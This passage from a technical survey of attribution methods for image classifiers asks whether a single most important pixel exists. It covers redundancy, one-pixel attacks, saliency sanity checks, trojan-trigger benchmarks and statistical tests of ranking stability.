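Knowing about the alternatives can reveal errors. ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and Chockler and colleagues found three separate regions that were each enough for that label. Two included part of the racket, but the third was part of the player's shorts, and the network was slightly more confident about it (0.25, against about 0.23 for the others). A map that highlighted only the racket would not have shown that the shorts were also enough.

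They also give an extreme case of redundancy. Suppose a network checks whether at least half of an image's $n$ pixels are green, and the image is entirely green. Any half of the pixels is then a minimal sufficient set, so for even $n$ the number of such sets is

$$\binom{n}{n/2}$$

Ten pixels already give 252 different sets of five, and every pixel plays the same role. The network's answer can be explained simply and completely without a most important pixel.

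Networks differ in how redundant they are. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, counted sufficient groups of patches in 5,000 ImageNet photographs and found averages of about 7 to 13 per image for 13 networks. The groups could overlap. LeViT-256, which had the most, averaged 12.6 groups of 5.5 patches, which would take about 69 patches without overlap, but the grid has only 49.

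Jiang and colleagues then removed patches from the groups one by one. Some networks behaved like the max example, with several small groups that were each enough for a confident classification. In others, confidence depended on many patches, and removing one lowered it only a little. The vision transformer Swin-T kept at least half of its original confidence on about 7,300 partial groups per image, compared with 330 for the older network VGG19. Neither pattern supports the idea of a single most important pixel, because in the first another group can replace the one that contains the top pixel, and in the second the evidence is spread over many places.

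Some images have no such alternatives. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), which uses a search tool called ReX, found no images with multiple explanations in any of its medical datasets. It also computes sets of pixels that are both sufficient (they give the original class on their own) and necessary (removing them changes the class). These sets are generally larger than those that are only sufficient. Finding one important region is therefore realistic for some kinds of image, but that region still contains many pixels.

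### A ranking that accounts for redundancy

ReX, on which MultEX builds, ranks pixels by their *responsibility* for the classification. A pixel's responsibility is $1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the smallest group that contains the pixel and in which every member has to change for the classification to change. This measure handles the earlier examples better than SHAP does:

| Network | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
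|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | 1 | 1 | |
| $\max(x_1, \min(x_2, x_3))$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $\min(x_1, \max(x_2, x_3))$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Pixel 1 now ranks first on its own only in the last network, which needs pixel 1 and at least one of the other two. In the other three networks, the pixels tie.

Computing this ranking exactly is not practical for a photograph because the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently for large inputs. ReX therefore approximates the ranking. It splits the image into four random parts, covers every combination of them, and tests which combinations still give the original class. It then divides the useful parts further, and repeats the process about 20 times from different random splits. The top pixel depends on these splits as well as on the network.

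An image's most important region, if it has one, depends on the network. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX to compare 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each network, they took the minimal sufficient set with the highest responsibility. It covered 5% of the image on average for one ConvNeXt network and 25% for an Inception network. In a photograph of a seashell, most of the networks they show relied on the upper part of the shell, while a ResNet152 needed only a few pixels elsewhere.

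### Sufficient pixels and sensitive pixels

In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) distinguish sensitive pixels from sufficient sets of pixels, which explains much of the disagreement between attribution methods. A pixel is sensitive if a small change to it changes the output. A set of pixels is sufficient if replacing the rest of the image preserves the output. In the smooth version of the max example, each pixel is sufficient on its own, but neither is sensitive because the gradient is zero.

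Their method, SEAMS, searches for sufficient pixels directly. It gives every pixel a mask value between 0 and 1, keeps the pixels with high values, and fills the rest of the image with a mixture of a blurred and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph. The search then adjusts the mask to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert g(\mathcal{A}(\tilde x)) - g(x) \big\rVert^2 + \lambda\alpha$$

Here $g$ is the output to preserve, $x$ is the original image and $\tilde x$ is the mixed one. The transformation $\mathcal{A}$ applies a random crop, shift or colour change, so the mask does not depend on one exact version of the image. The number $\alpha$ controls how much of the image the mask may keep, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping more.

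To compare methods, Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the top 10% of pixels from each map, estimated the others from their surroundings, and measured the probability of the original class. The table gives the averages for the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

| Method | Class probability with 10% of pixels kept |
|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2% |
| DAVE, a recent method for vision transformers | 56.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.0% |
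| Gradient times input | 27.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 14.3% |

SmoothGrad, which did best in Nieradzik and colleagues' test using tiny brightness changes, did worst of all the methods here. That fits the distinction between sensitivity, which their test measures, and sufficiency, which this one measures. SEAMS had an advantage, however, because it optimises almost exactly what this test measures. Its lead also depends on when the search stops. It scored 79.6% after 50 steps but only about 73% after 500, because a longer search shrinks the mask and leaves fewer pixels ranked.

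Most values in the finished masks are close to 0 or 1, so a group of pixels effectively ties for most important. This is expected when the goal is to find pixels sufficient to preserve the output, because the pixels preserve it together and none would do so alone.

The masks again depended on the network. When Trędowicz and colleagues repeated the search on the same network from different random starts, the masks correlated at 0.83 to 0.87. Masks from two different networks, ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, correlated at only 0.27 to 0.33. Both sets of masks preserved their own network's output about equally well.

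### When one pixel changes the answer

The best-known evidence that a single pixel can change a network's classification comes from attacks. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) tried to make networks misclassify photographs by changing one pixel to any colour. They used differential evolution, a search that starts with several hundred random guesses, each a position and a colour. It repeatedly combines guesses into new ones and keeps whichever brings the network closer to misclassifying the photograph.

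They tested the attack on two versions of CIFAR-10. One was the original test set, from which they used only photographs that the networks classified correctly. The other, from the competition site Kaggle, contains blurred, rotated and otherwise altered photographs, and there they also used images that the networks misclassified before the attack. The table gives the percentage of images for which they found a successful change.

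| Network | Original CIFAR-10 | Kaggle version | Kaggle version, random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 22.6 | 68.7 | 49.7 |
| Network in Network | 35.2 | 72.9 | 41.7 |
| VGG16 | 31.4 | 63.5 | 15.6 |

The original test set is the fairer measure. Altering one pixel was enough to change the classification of about a quarter to a third of its photographs. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded for 16% of 150 photographs against AlexNet, an old network that classified only 57% of the unaltered images correctly.

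A single pixel can sometimes matter a great deal, but the last column of the table suggests that it need not be one particular pixel, because changing random pixels to random colours often worked too. It is hard to calculate how common such pixels are, since Su and colleagues describe the random search both as 100 attempts per image and as using 80,000 evaluations. Success within 100 attempts would mean that many different pixels could work.

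*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) counted the pixels that could each change the label alone in 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. An image of a 7 had 47 such pixels, and an image of a 2 had exactly one. At least by this measure, that 2 comes closer than any other image here to having a single most important pixel.

When changing one pixel fools a classifier, changing a neighbouring pixel often works as well. In *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) took successful attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs and applied the same colour change to a different pixel.

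| Where they made the change | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| A random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| A random pixel next to the original one | 33.1% | 31.3% |

Vargas and Su conclude that the weak point is a receptive field, the small area of the image to which a neuron responds, rather than a single pixel or neuron. The figures support this in part. If an adjacent pixel works about a third of the time, on average two or three of the eight neighbours could replace the original. But moving the change by one pixel usually makes it fail, so the exact position matters more than a purely regional view would predict, although a search that also adjusted the colour might succeed at more of the neighbours.

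### Changing an answer and explaining it

A pixel that can change the answer need not explain it. Suppose an image has three pixels with values 1, 1 and 0, and the network computes two class scores:

$$S_{\text{cat}} = x_1 + x_2, \qquad S_{\text{dog}} = 3x_3$$

The cat score is 2 and the dog score is 0, so the answer is "cat". Turning pixel 3 white raises the dog score to 3 and changes the answer. Turning either of the other pixels black lowers the cat score to 1, which is still higher than the dog score. Pixel 3 is the only one that can change the answer by itself, but it contributes nothing to the cat score, so an attribution map for "cat" correctly gives it zero.

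One-pixel attacks therefore do not show that a map's top pixel is meaningful, and a map is not wrong just because an attacker would choose a different pixel. Gradient saliency also describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas the successful attacks altered each colour channel of the pixel by an average of 123 to 158 steps out of 255.

The effect of an attack inside the network doesn't reliably identify the most important pixel either. Vargas and Su followed the effects of single-pixel changes through the layers of a ResNet and found that failed attacks could spread as widely as successful ones. One failed attack strongly affected the last layer but lowered the network's confidence only from 100% to 99%.

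### Whether an edge is a better candidate

An edge may seem a more natural target than a pixel, because many networks respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. The simplest edge detector subtracts one neighbour from the other, $S = a - b$. Its derivatives are 1 and −1, so gradient saliency gives the two pixels scores of equal size. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, gradient times input gives 1 and −0.2, which ranks the brighter pixel first. How credit for the difference is divided between the two pixels therefore depends on the attribution method.

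Looking for edges resolves this tie but doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. If a network can recognise a door from either of its vertical edges, neither edge is the most important, for the same reason that neither pixel was the most important in the max example.

A bright edge in an attribution map may also come from the image itself. A plain edge detector scores each pixel by how much it differs from its neighbours, without using the network. Its output often looks like a sensible attribution map because objects have outlines. It can even do well in faithfulness tests, as it did when Tomsett and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked pixels first.

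### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests to catch maps of this kind. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and compares the maps from before and after. It randomizes either every layer in turn, starting from the output, or a single layer while leaving the others intact. The second test trains a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it has no real connection between image and class to learn, and compares its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

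If a model outputs a weighted sum of two pixels, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, its gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map. If a method produces the same map whatever the weights are, the map cannot describe what the network learned.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes their results for a photograph of a bird. The plain gradient map changed greatly as the scrambling progressed. SmoothGrad's map also changed greatly, but it came to resemble a noisy edge detector instead of pure noise. The outline of the bird stayed visible throughout in the gradient times input map.

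The arithmetic of gradient times input explains the outline. Take a row of five pixels on a black background:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input, trained | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Gradient, scrambled network | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
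| Gradient times input, scrambled | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.45 | 0 |

Both maps highlight only pixels 3 and 4, because multiplying by zero removes the background whatever the gradient is. The outline is the same in both, but the top pixel has moved from pixel 4 to pixel 3. A stable outline therefore does not show that the ranking within it is stable, or that the ranking is independent of the network.

Later writers have sometimes overstated the result. Jiang and colleagues, for example, write that such tests showed most gradient-based methods to be independent of the model's predictions and to work mainly as edge detectors. This description does not fit the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, whose maps changed strongly in the bird example.

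### Objections to the scrambling test

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) raises two objections to the version of the test that scrambles the network from the output downwards. First, a map of random noise scores very well because it never looks the same twice, so the test favours noisy methods, including those whose maps are erratic because of shattered gradients. Second, the test may reward a map for changing even when the scrambling has little effect on the network's output or on what the network ignores.

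To see why the second objection matters, suppose the early layers of a network pass on only the bird's pixels and discard the background. Scrambling the final layer changes how the network combines the bird's pixels, but it cannot make the background affect the output. A faithful map has to leave the background dark before and after the scrambling, so the two maps should look similar, and the test would count that similarity as a fault.

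Defenders of the test have a good answer to the first objection. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out, Adebayo and colleagues set the test up as a necessary condition. Noise can meet a necessary condition without being a good explanation. This answer works only if researchers use the test to rule methods out, not to rank them by how much their maps change. It does not meet the second objection, because in that case a faithful map could fail the test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* warns against using the test as the only reason to choose or dismiss a method, but does not ask researchers to abandon it.

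The test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new type of vision transformer and took the low similarity between the maps before and after scrambling as a sign that they show what the model responds to. By the first objection, low similarity alone is weak support for that conclusion, because noise would also produce it.

### Planted triggers

A more direct approach is to build a network whose reason for an answer is known in advance. Casper and colleagues did this in 2023 with trojans, which are hidden rules that a network learns during training. When a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in an image, the network outputs a class the attacker chose. A correct attribution map should then highlight the trigger.

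They ran 16 attribution methods from Captum, a widely used software library, on images with triggers. The correct map was 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else, and the methods' scores ranged from −1 to 1. They measured each method's error as the average absolute difference between its map and the correct one. For comparison, they also measured the error of a simple edge detector and a blank map of zeros.

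Most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but all except occlusion lost to the blank map almost every time. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus had introduced ten years earlier, consistently beat the blank map.

Losing to a blank map sounds damning, but the measure is partly to blame. Suppose a trigger of 64 by 64 pixels lies in an image of 224 by 224. The total error of each map is then as follows:

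| Map | Total error |
|---|---|
| Blank | 4,096 |
| 1 on a single trigger pixel, 0 elsewhere | 4,095 |
| 1 on the whole trigger, 0.1 on every other pixel | 4,608 |

The third map ranks every trigger pixel above every other pixel, but it scores worse than the blank map because of its faint background. The second map marks only one correct pixel and scores better than the blank map. A method can therefore fail this test even if its top pixel is always on the trigger. The published comparison does not show how often that happened.

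For the same reason, beating the blank map is a low bar, and the failure of 15 methods to do so shows mainly that they spread their scores widely. Checking only whether the top pixel lies on the trigger would be fairer to someone who relies on that pixel. This check would work like the pointing game, but without the doubt about whether the network used the marked object. The most important pixel would be known only if the trigger were a single pixel, because a trigger of many pixels would leave open which of them mattered most.

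## How to test whether a pixel's first place is secure

Software ranks one pixel first even when an image has no single most important pixel, so a user needs a way to check whether that pixel's lead is due to chance. The effect of chance is easiest to see in LIME and sampled SHAP, which sample at random and can rank a different pixel first on a second run.

### The winner test

Shapley sampling is the simplest way to estimate a pixel's SHAP score. It draws $n$ random sets of other pixels, measures how much the class score changes when the pixel is added to each set, and averages the changes. The estimate's standard error, its typical distance from the result of unlimited sampling, is the standard deviation of the changes divided by $\sqrt{n}$. If the standard deviation is 1, the standard error is 0.1 after 100 draws and 0.05 after 400.

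Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, use these standard errors to test whether the top feature would still come first with unlimited sampling. The underlying theory is in *Gaussian Rank Verification* (2025), which they wrote with Will Fithian. Let $x_1$ be the highest estimated score, $x_j$ the score of a rival, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_j$ their standard errors. The test calculates a p-value for each rival:

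$$p_{1j} = \frac{1 - \Phi\big((x_1 - m_j)/s_j\big)}{1 - \Phi\big((t_j - m_j)/s_j\big)}, \qquad m_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2 x_1 + \sigma_1^2 x_j}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_j^2}, \qquad s_j^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^4}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_j^2}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The number $m_j$ is the best estimate of the score pixel 1 and rival $j$ would share if they were equally important. The threshold $t_j$, which pixel 1 had to exceed to come first, is the larger of $m_j$ and the highest score among the other rivals. The p-value is therefore the probability that pixel 1 would score at least $x_1$, given that it came first and had no real advantage over rival $j$. First place is secure at the 5% level if the p-value is at most 0.05 for every rival.

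Suppose the top two pixels score 1.0 and 0.8, each with a standard error of 0.1. Then $m_j$ is 0.9, $s_j$ is about 0.071 and the p-value is about 0.16, so the test does not establish that the higher-scoring pixel's first place is secure. Four times as many draws would halve the standard errors. If the scores stayed the same, the p-value would fall to about 0.005, and first place would be secure.

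When all the standard errors are equal, it is enough to test the runner-up, whose score must be at least 2.77 standard errors below the winner's. When they differ, a lower-ranked pixel can be harder to rule out. In the example with standard errors of 0.05, the winner is clearly ahead of the runner-up, but it would not be clearly ahead of a third pixel with a score of 0.7 and a standard error of 0.5. That pixel's p-value would be about 0.55, because its true score could easily be above 1.0.

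The winner test needs no correction for the number of pixels, because it depends on the gap between the top two scores. If all 50,176 pixels had the same true score and independent errors, the highest score would typically be about 4.2 standard errors too high. But the second-highest would be almost as inflated, so the gap between them would typically be only about 0.2 standard errors. A procedure that corrects for every possible pair would have to allow for about 1.26 billion pairs. Goldwasser and Hooker compared their test with one that makes such a correction, and theirs tended to confirm more of the top ranks.

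### From first place to the top K

The same test can confirm the order of several top features. After confirming first place, it compares the second feature with everything below it, then the third, and stops at the first failure. A separate version ignores the order within the top K features and checks only that each of them ranks above every other feature.

A user can sometimes report which pixels matter most without being able to say which of them comes first. Suppose three pixels have scores of 1.0, 0.98 and 0.5, each with a standard error of 0.1. The p-value for the difference between the top two is about 0.89, but both score higher than the third with p-values below 0.001.

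*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes a similar fallback for decision-tree models whose stored values are uncertain. If some neighbouring ranks are too close to separate, the method may still certify a ranking in tiers. Any comparison of two features should use the same stored values for both. If one feature's score ranges from 0.7 to 0.9 and another's from 0.6 to 0.8, the ranges overlap, but if the scores rise and fall together, the first feature always leads by 0.1.

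### How often first place passes

Goldwasser and Hooker tried the winner test on neural networks for five tabular datasets with 12 to 30 features each. For 30 inputs from each dataset, they ran two versions of sampled SHAP 50 times and counted how often a wrong ranking passed the test. At the 5% level, this happened in at most 4% of runs for any input.

A run counted as error-free even if the test confirmed nothing, so the low error rate does not show how often the test can confirm a top feature. On the German Credit dataset, which has 20 features, the test failed to confirm the top feature at the 5% level for more than a quarter of the inputs, but for one input it confirmed the order of the top six.

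When the test fails, the user can draw more samples. If $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the standard deviations of the individual changes for the top two features, the number of draws needed for each is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{x_1 - x_2}\right)^2 (\tau_1^2 + \tau_2^2)$$

If both standard deviations are 1, testing a lead of 0.2 takes about 192 draws per feature, and testing a lead of 0.02 takes about 19,200. Each draw requires two runs of the network, so even 192 draws for every pixel of a 224 by 224 image would require about 19 million runs.

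Users can't keep sampling and retesting until the test passes, because each retest is another chance to get a false winner. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. SPRT-SHAP applies a stricter test that remains valid however often the user checks. StableSHAP discards the draws for any pair it cannot separate and starts again with a sample size from the formula above. With a permitted error rate of 10%, StableSHAP got the order of the top two features wrong in at most 8% of runs for any input. SPRT-SHAP made no such errors, but on one of the five datasets it failed to confirm the order within its sampling limit.

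### When the errors move together

The winner test assumes the errors in different scores are independent. This is true for Shapley sampling, which draws separate sets for each pixel. KernelSHAP uses the same draws for every score, so its errors can be correlated. Even so, the test stayed within its error limit in Goldwasser and Hooker's experiments.

Sood (2025), in *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure*, extends the test to correlated errors and to a top-K set of any size. What matters is the standard error of the lead. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, it is

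$$\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

For scores of 1.0 and 0.8 with standard errors of 0.1, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors reduces the p-value from 0.16 to 0.046, just enough to establish first place. A positive correlation helps because shared errors move both scores in the same direction, so the difference between them changes little.

The idea also applies to SmoothGrad, since each noisy copy of the image is a random draw. In the earlier example of two pixels near a kink, one pixel scores 2 and the other scores 1 in each copy, so the first pixel's lead over the second is either +1 or −1, and it averages about 0.04. Establishing which pixel ranks first would take about 2,700 copies, far more than the usual 50.

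### Measuring the overlap between repeated runs

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, repeat the whole attribution 50 times for each input and compare the resulting distributions of scores. If $p$ and $q$ are the distributions for two features, the distance between them is

$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Conti and colleagues rank the features by average score and find the longest list, starting from the top, in which every distance is at least 0.9. They call the attribution k-stable, where $k$ is the length of this list.

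A list of one feature always qualifies because it contains no pair to compare, so a result of $k = 1$ does not show that the top feature's first place is secure. That takes a result of at least $k = 2$, which means the top feature's scores are clearly separate from the runner-up's.

For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a difference of $\Delta$ between their averages, the distance is

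$$d = 2 - \frac{1}{\Phi(\Delta/2\sigma)}$$

On this measure, average scores of 1.0 and 0.8 are 0.81 apart if the standard deviation is 0.1, and 0.98 apart if it is 0.05. A pixel needs a lead of 2.67 standard deviations to pass the 0.9 threshold, close to the 2.77 standard errors needed in the winner test.

The two tests can still disagree, because k-stability describes how reliable a single run is. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 50 runs has a standard error of 0.014. The winner test, applied to those averages, would easily confirm a lead of 0.2, although the distance of 0.81 is too small for k-stability. A user who has made 50 runs can therefore rely on the averages even when a single run would be unreliable.

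A large difference in spread can also make the distance measure misleading. Two features with the same average score but standard deviations of 1 and 12 are about 0.91 apart, so they pass the threshold although neither is more important. Conti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The experiment compared LIME, SHAP, DiCE (which looks for input changes that would alter the prediction) and a baseline that assigns random scores. It used tabular data on customer churn, diabetes, heart disease and mobile phone prices. The table gives the percentage of inputs on which each method's $k$ was no higher than the random baseline's, for a random forest model.

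| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer churn | 18 | 0 | 96 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0 | 34 |
| Heart disease | 20 | 16 | 64 |
| Mobile phones | 0 | 2 | 82 |

Random scores overlap heavily, so the baseline's $k$ is presumably 1. If so, the table shows how often the top feature had no support. SHAP did best overall, partly because it used enough samples that its scores on the churn and diabetes data were almost identical in every run. With fewer samples, it would have looked less stable.

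As in the winner test, a group of top features can be secure even if the order within it isn't. On the churn data, LIME's top six features were clearly separate from the rest for about 60% of inputs, but its top four were for only about 30%. The best place to divide a ranking is where the scores drop sharply, which may not be after the first feature.

### Why many pixels are harder to separate

In an experiment with artificial data, Conti and colleagues added features while keeping the true importances between 0 and 0.4, and $k$ fell as the scores became more crowded. Five features spaced evenly over that range are 0.1 apart. The 50,176 pixels of a photograph, spaced the same way, would be 0.000008 apart, and separating neighbours that close would take about 157 million times as many random draws as separating the five features.

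Real scores are not evenly spaced, and the highest may be much higher than the others. But neighbouring pixels often show the same part of an object, so a network may respond to them in nearly the same way. In that case, more sampling measures a very small lead more precisely. If the two highest true scores are equal, no amount of sampling can identify a single most important pixel.

### Changing the training data

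More sampling cannot show whether the same feature would come first in a model trained on slightly different data. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) test this by bootstrapping. They draw a new training set at random from the original one, allowing repeats, so it contains about 63% of the original examples. They train a new model on this set, calculate SHAP scores on the examples left out, and repeat the process many times.

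Each feature's final score combines three results:

$$\text{RoSHAP} = (1 - P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

Here $P_0$ is the share of repetitions in which the feature scored zero, $m$ is the median of its nonzero scores, and $s$ is the standard deviation of its scores. Suppose feature A has a median of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, feature B has 0.8 and 0.2, and neither ever scores zero. A then gets 2.0 and B gets 3.2. B ranks first because its scores vary less, so the top feature does not necessarily have the largest effect.

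Xiang and colleagues tested RoSHAP on artificial data with 1,000 features, only ten of which were informative. A single SHAP run gave the strongest of the ten a score of zero. RoSHAP ranked that feature first with 1,000 repetitions, but second with only ten, narrowly behind another informative feature. Even a ranking designed for stability can therefore change which feature comes first when there are few repetitions.

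In one experiment, a vision transformer was trained on 50 resampled versions of CIFAR-10, with each image divided into 576 patches. For one photograph of a ship, the highest-scoring patch was on the water in one repetition and on the ship in another. The combined map mainly highlighted the ship. This is a single chosen example, so it shows that the top patch can move but not how often. Like an average over retrained networks, the combined map describes a group of models and may not describe the one in use.

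### Certifying pixels against small changes to the image

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, provide a guarantee for individual pixels when the image changes. It works with any attribution method:

1. Choose a percentage K, such as 10%.
2. Make 100 copies of the image with random noise and compute an attribution map for each.
3. In every map, mark each pixel as inside or outside the top K%.
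4. Certify a pixel as "important" or "not important" if the results show with high confidence that it would get the same mark in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies. Otherwise, abstain.

If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the required share is $\tau$, the certified mark cannot change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

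The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the image values. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the limit is about 0.10. If image values run from 0 to 1, changing all 150,528 of them by one brightness step gives a total change of about 1.5, or 15 times the limit. The attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues, which could move every value by up to eight steps, far exceed the limit.

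The guarantee applies to the vote among noisy copies, not to the original attribution map. A certified pixel can still drop out of the top K% in the map of one slightly altered image, because certification doesn't require every copy to agree.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks. Among maps computed at the level of the image's pixels, RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation. RISE applies thousands of random masks to the image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that produce a high class score. The masks are enlarged from a 6 by 6 grid, so neighbouring pixels get similar scores, which probably helps the map withstand noise. On ResNet-18, the methods based on a backward pass other than layer-wise relevance propagation, including gradient saliency and integrated gradients, had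 almost no certified pixels in the main comparison.

### What happens as K shrinks

As K fell, fewer pixels were certified as important and more were certified as unimportant. The increase is partly automatic, because even in a map of pure noise, each pixel would fall outside the top 5% in about 95% of the copies. With enough copies, every pixel would be certified as unimportant. For a small K, the share of pixels certified as important is therefore much more informative than the total share certified.

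The smallest K that Anani and colleagues show is 5%, or about 2,500 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Testing the top pixel alone would need a K of about 0.002%. To qualify, the same pixel would have to come first in more than three quarters of the noisy copies. If two neighbouring pixels each came first in half of the copies, neither would qualify, even if they always held the top two places.

Raising the required share to 95% would make the guarantee cover larger changes, but no method had any certified pixels at that setting because 100 copies were too few. If a pixel's true share were exactly 95%, all 100 copies would still agree about 0.6% of the time. The test permitted an error rate of only 0.1%, so even unanimous agreement was not enough to certify a pixel. Meeting a stricter requirement would take more copies as well as a steadier map.

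Gu and colleagues relax the requirement differently. Their algorithm can guarantee either that a class activation map's top-k set stays the same or that its members stay within a larger set. For a single pixel, the second guarantee could mean that the top-ranked pixel stays among the top ten. In their example, making the larger set slightly bigger allowed noticeably larger changes to the image, but each further increase added less.

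They also derive a direct formula for how much change a ranking can withstand. For the top pixel alone, it becomes

$$r = \min_j \frac{M_1 - M_j}{L_j}$$

Here $M_1 - M_j$ is the top pixel's lead over pixel $j$, and $L_j$ is the fastest rate at which that lead can change as the image changes. If the lead over the runner-up is 0.1 and can change at a rate of 20, the runner-up cannot take first place until some image value changes by at least 0.005. If the lead over a third pixel is 0.3 but can change at a rate of 100, that pixel could take first place after a change of 0.003. So, as in the winner test, the first pixel that could overtake the top one need not be the runner-up. Gu and colleagues did not test this formula because the available methods for estimating $L_j$ were either too loose or too slow.

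### Guarantees about the prediction

Some stability guarantees apply to the network's prediction rather than the ranking. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, keep the top-ranked parts of an image, hide the rest, and check whether the prediction stays the same when they reveal a few more parts. In one photograph, the parts that LIME selected were enough for a network to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but revealing three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

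They define soft stability as the probability that the prediction stays the same when up to $r$ randomly chosen parts join the selection. A user can estimate it by trying $N$ random additions. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability, with a chance of at most $\delta$ of missing by more, it is enough to have

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

150 random additions are enough for an error of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence, however many patches the image has. Jin and colleagues divided 2,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 patches each and kept the top quarter. LIME and SHAP made the most stable selections for the vision networks, and all the attribution methods made more stable selections than random choice did.

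These results don't measure whether first place is secure. Swapping the top two patches leaves the selection unchanged, so its soft stability stays the same. A selection can have perfect soft stability even if its highest-ranked patch changes on every run.

### What a repeatable winner can still get wrong

Each test holds some things fixed, so passing one says little about the others.

| Test | What varies | What the result supports |
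|---|---|---|
| Winner test | Random draws within the method | The same feature would come first with unlimited sampling |
| k-stability, with $k$ of at least 2 | Repeated runs of the method | The top two features have clearly separate scores |
| RoSHAP | Training examples and the fitted model | The feature contributes strongly and steadily across refits |
| Pixel-level certificate | Small changes to the image | The pixel's mark in the noisy vote stays the same |
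| Soft stability | Parts added to the explanation | The prediction usually stays the same |

None of these tests accounts for the choice of attribution method, and none shows by itself that the top-ranked pixel is the right one. Conti and colleagues point out that a method can achieve perfect k-stability by giving every feature an arbitrary fixed score. Anani and colleagues found real maps that were stable but uninformative. When they computed gradient saliency and guided backpropagation at the last layer of ResNet-18, nearly all the pixels were certified as stable, but the maps were almost constant grid patterns. In a test with four photographs arranged in a square, these maps were no better than chance at locating the correct one.

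Two sound methods can rank different pixels first, with both first places equally secure, as gradient saliency and gradient times input did for the earlier weighted sum of two pixels. Neither method uses random draws, so sampling noise cannot change either result, and more runs would repeat the disagreement. Tiny changes to the image also cannot change which pixel either method ranks first.
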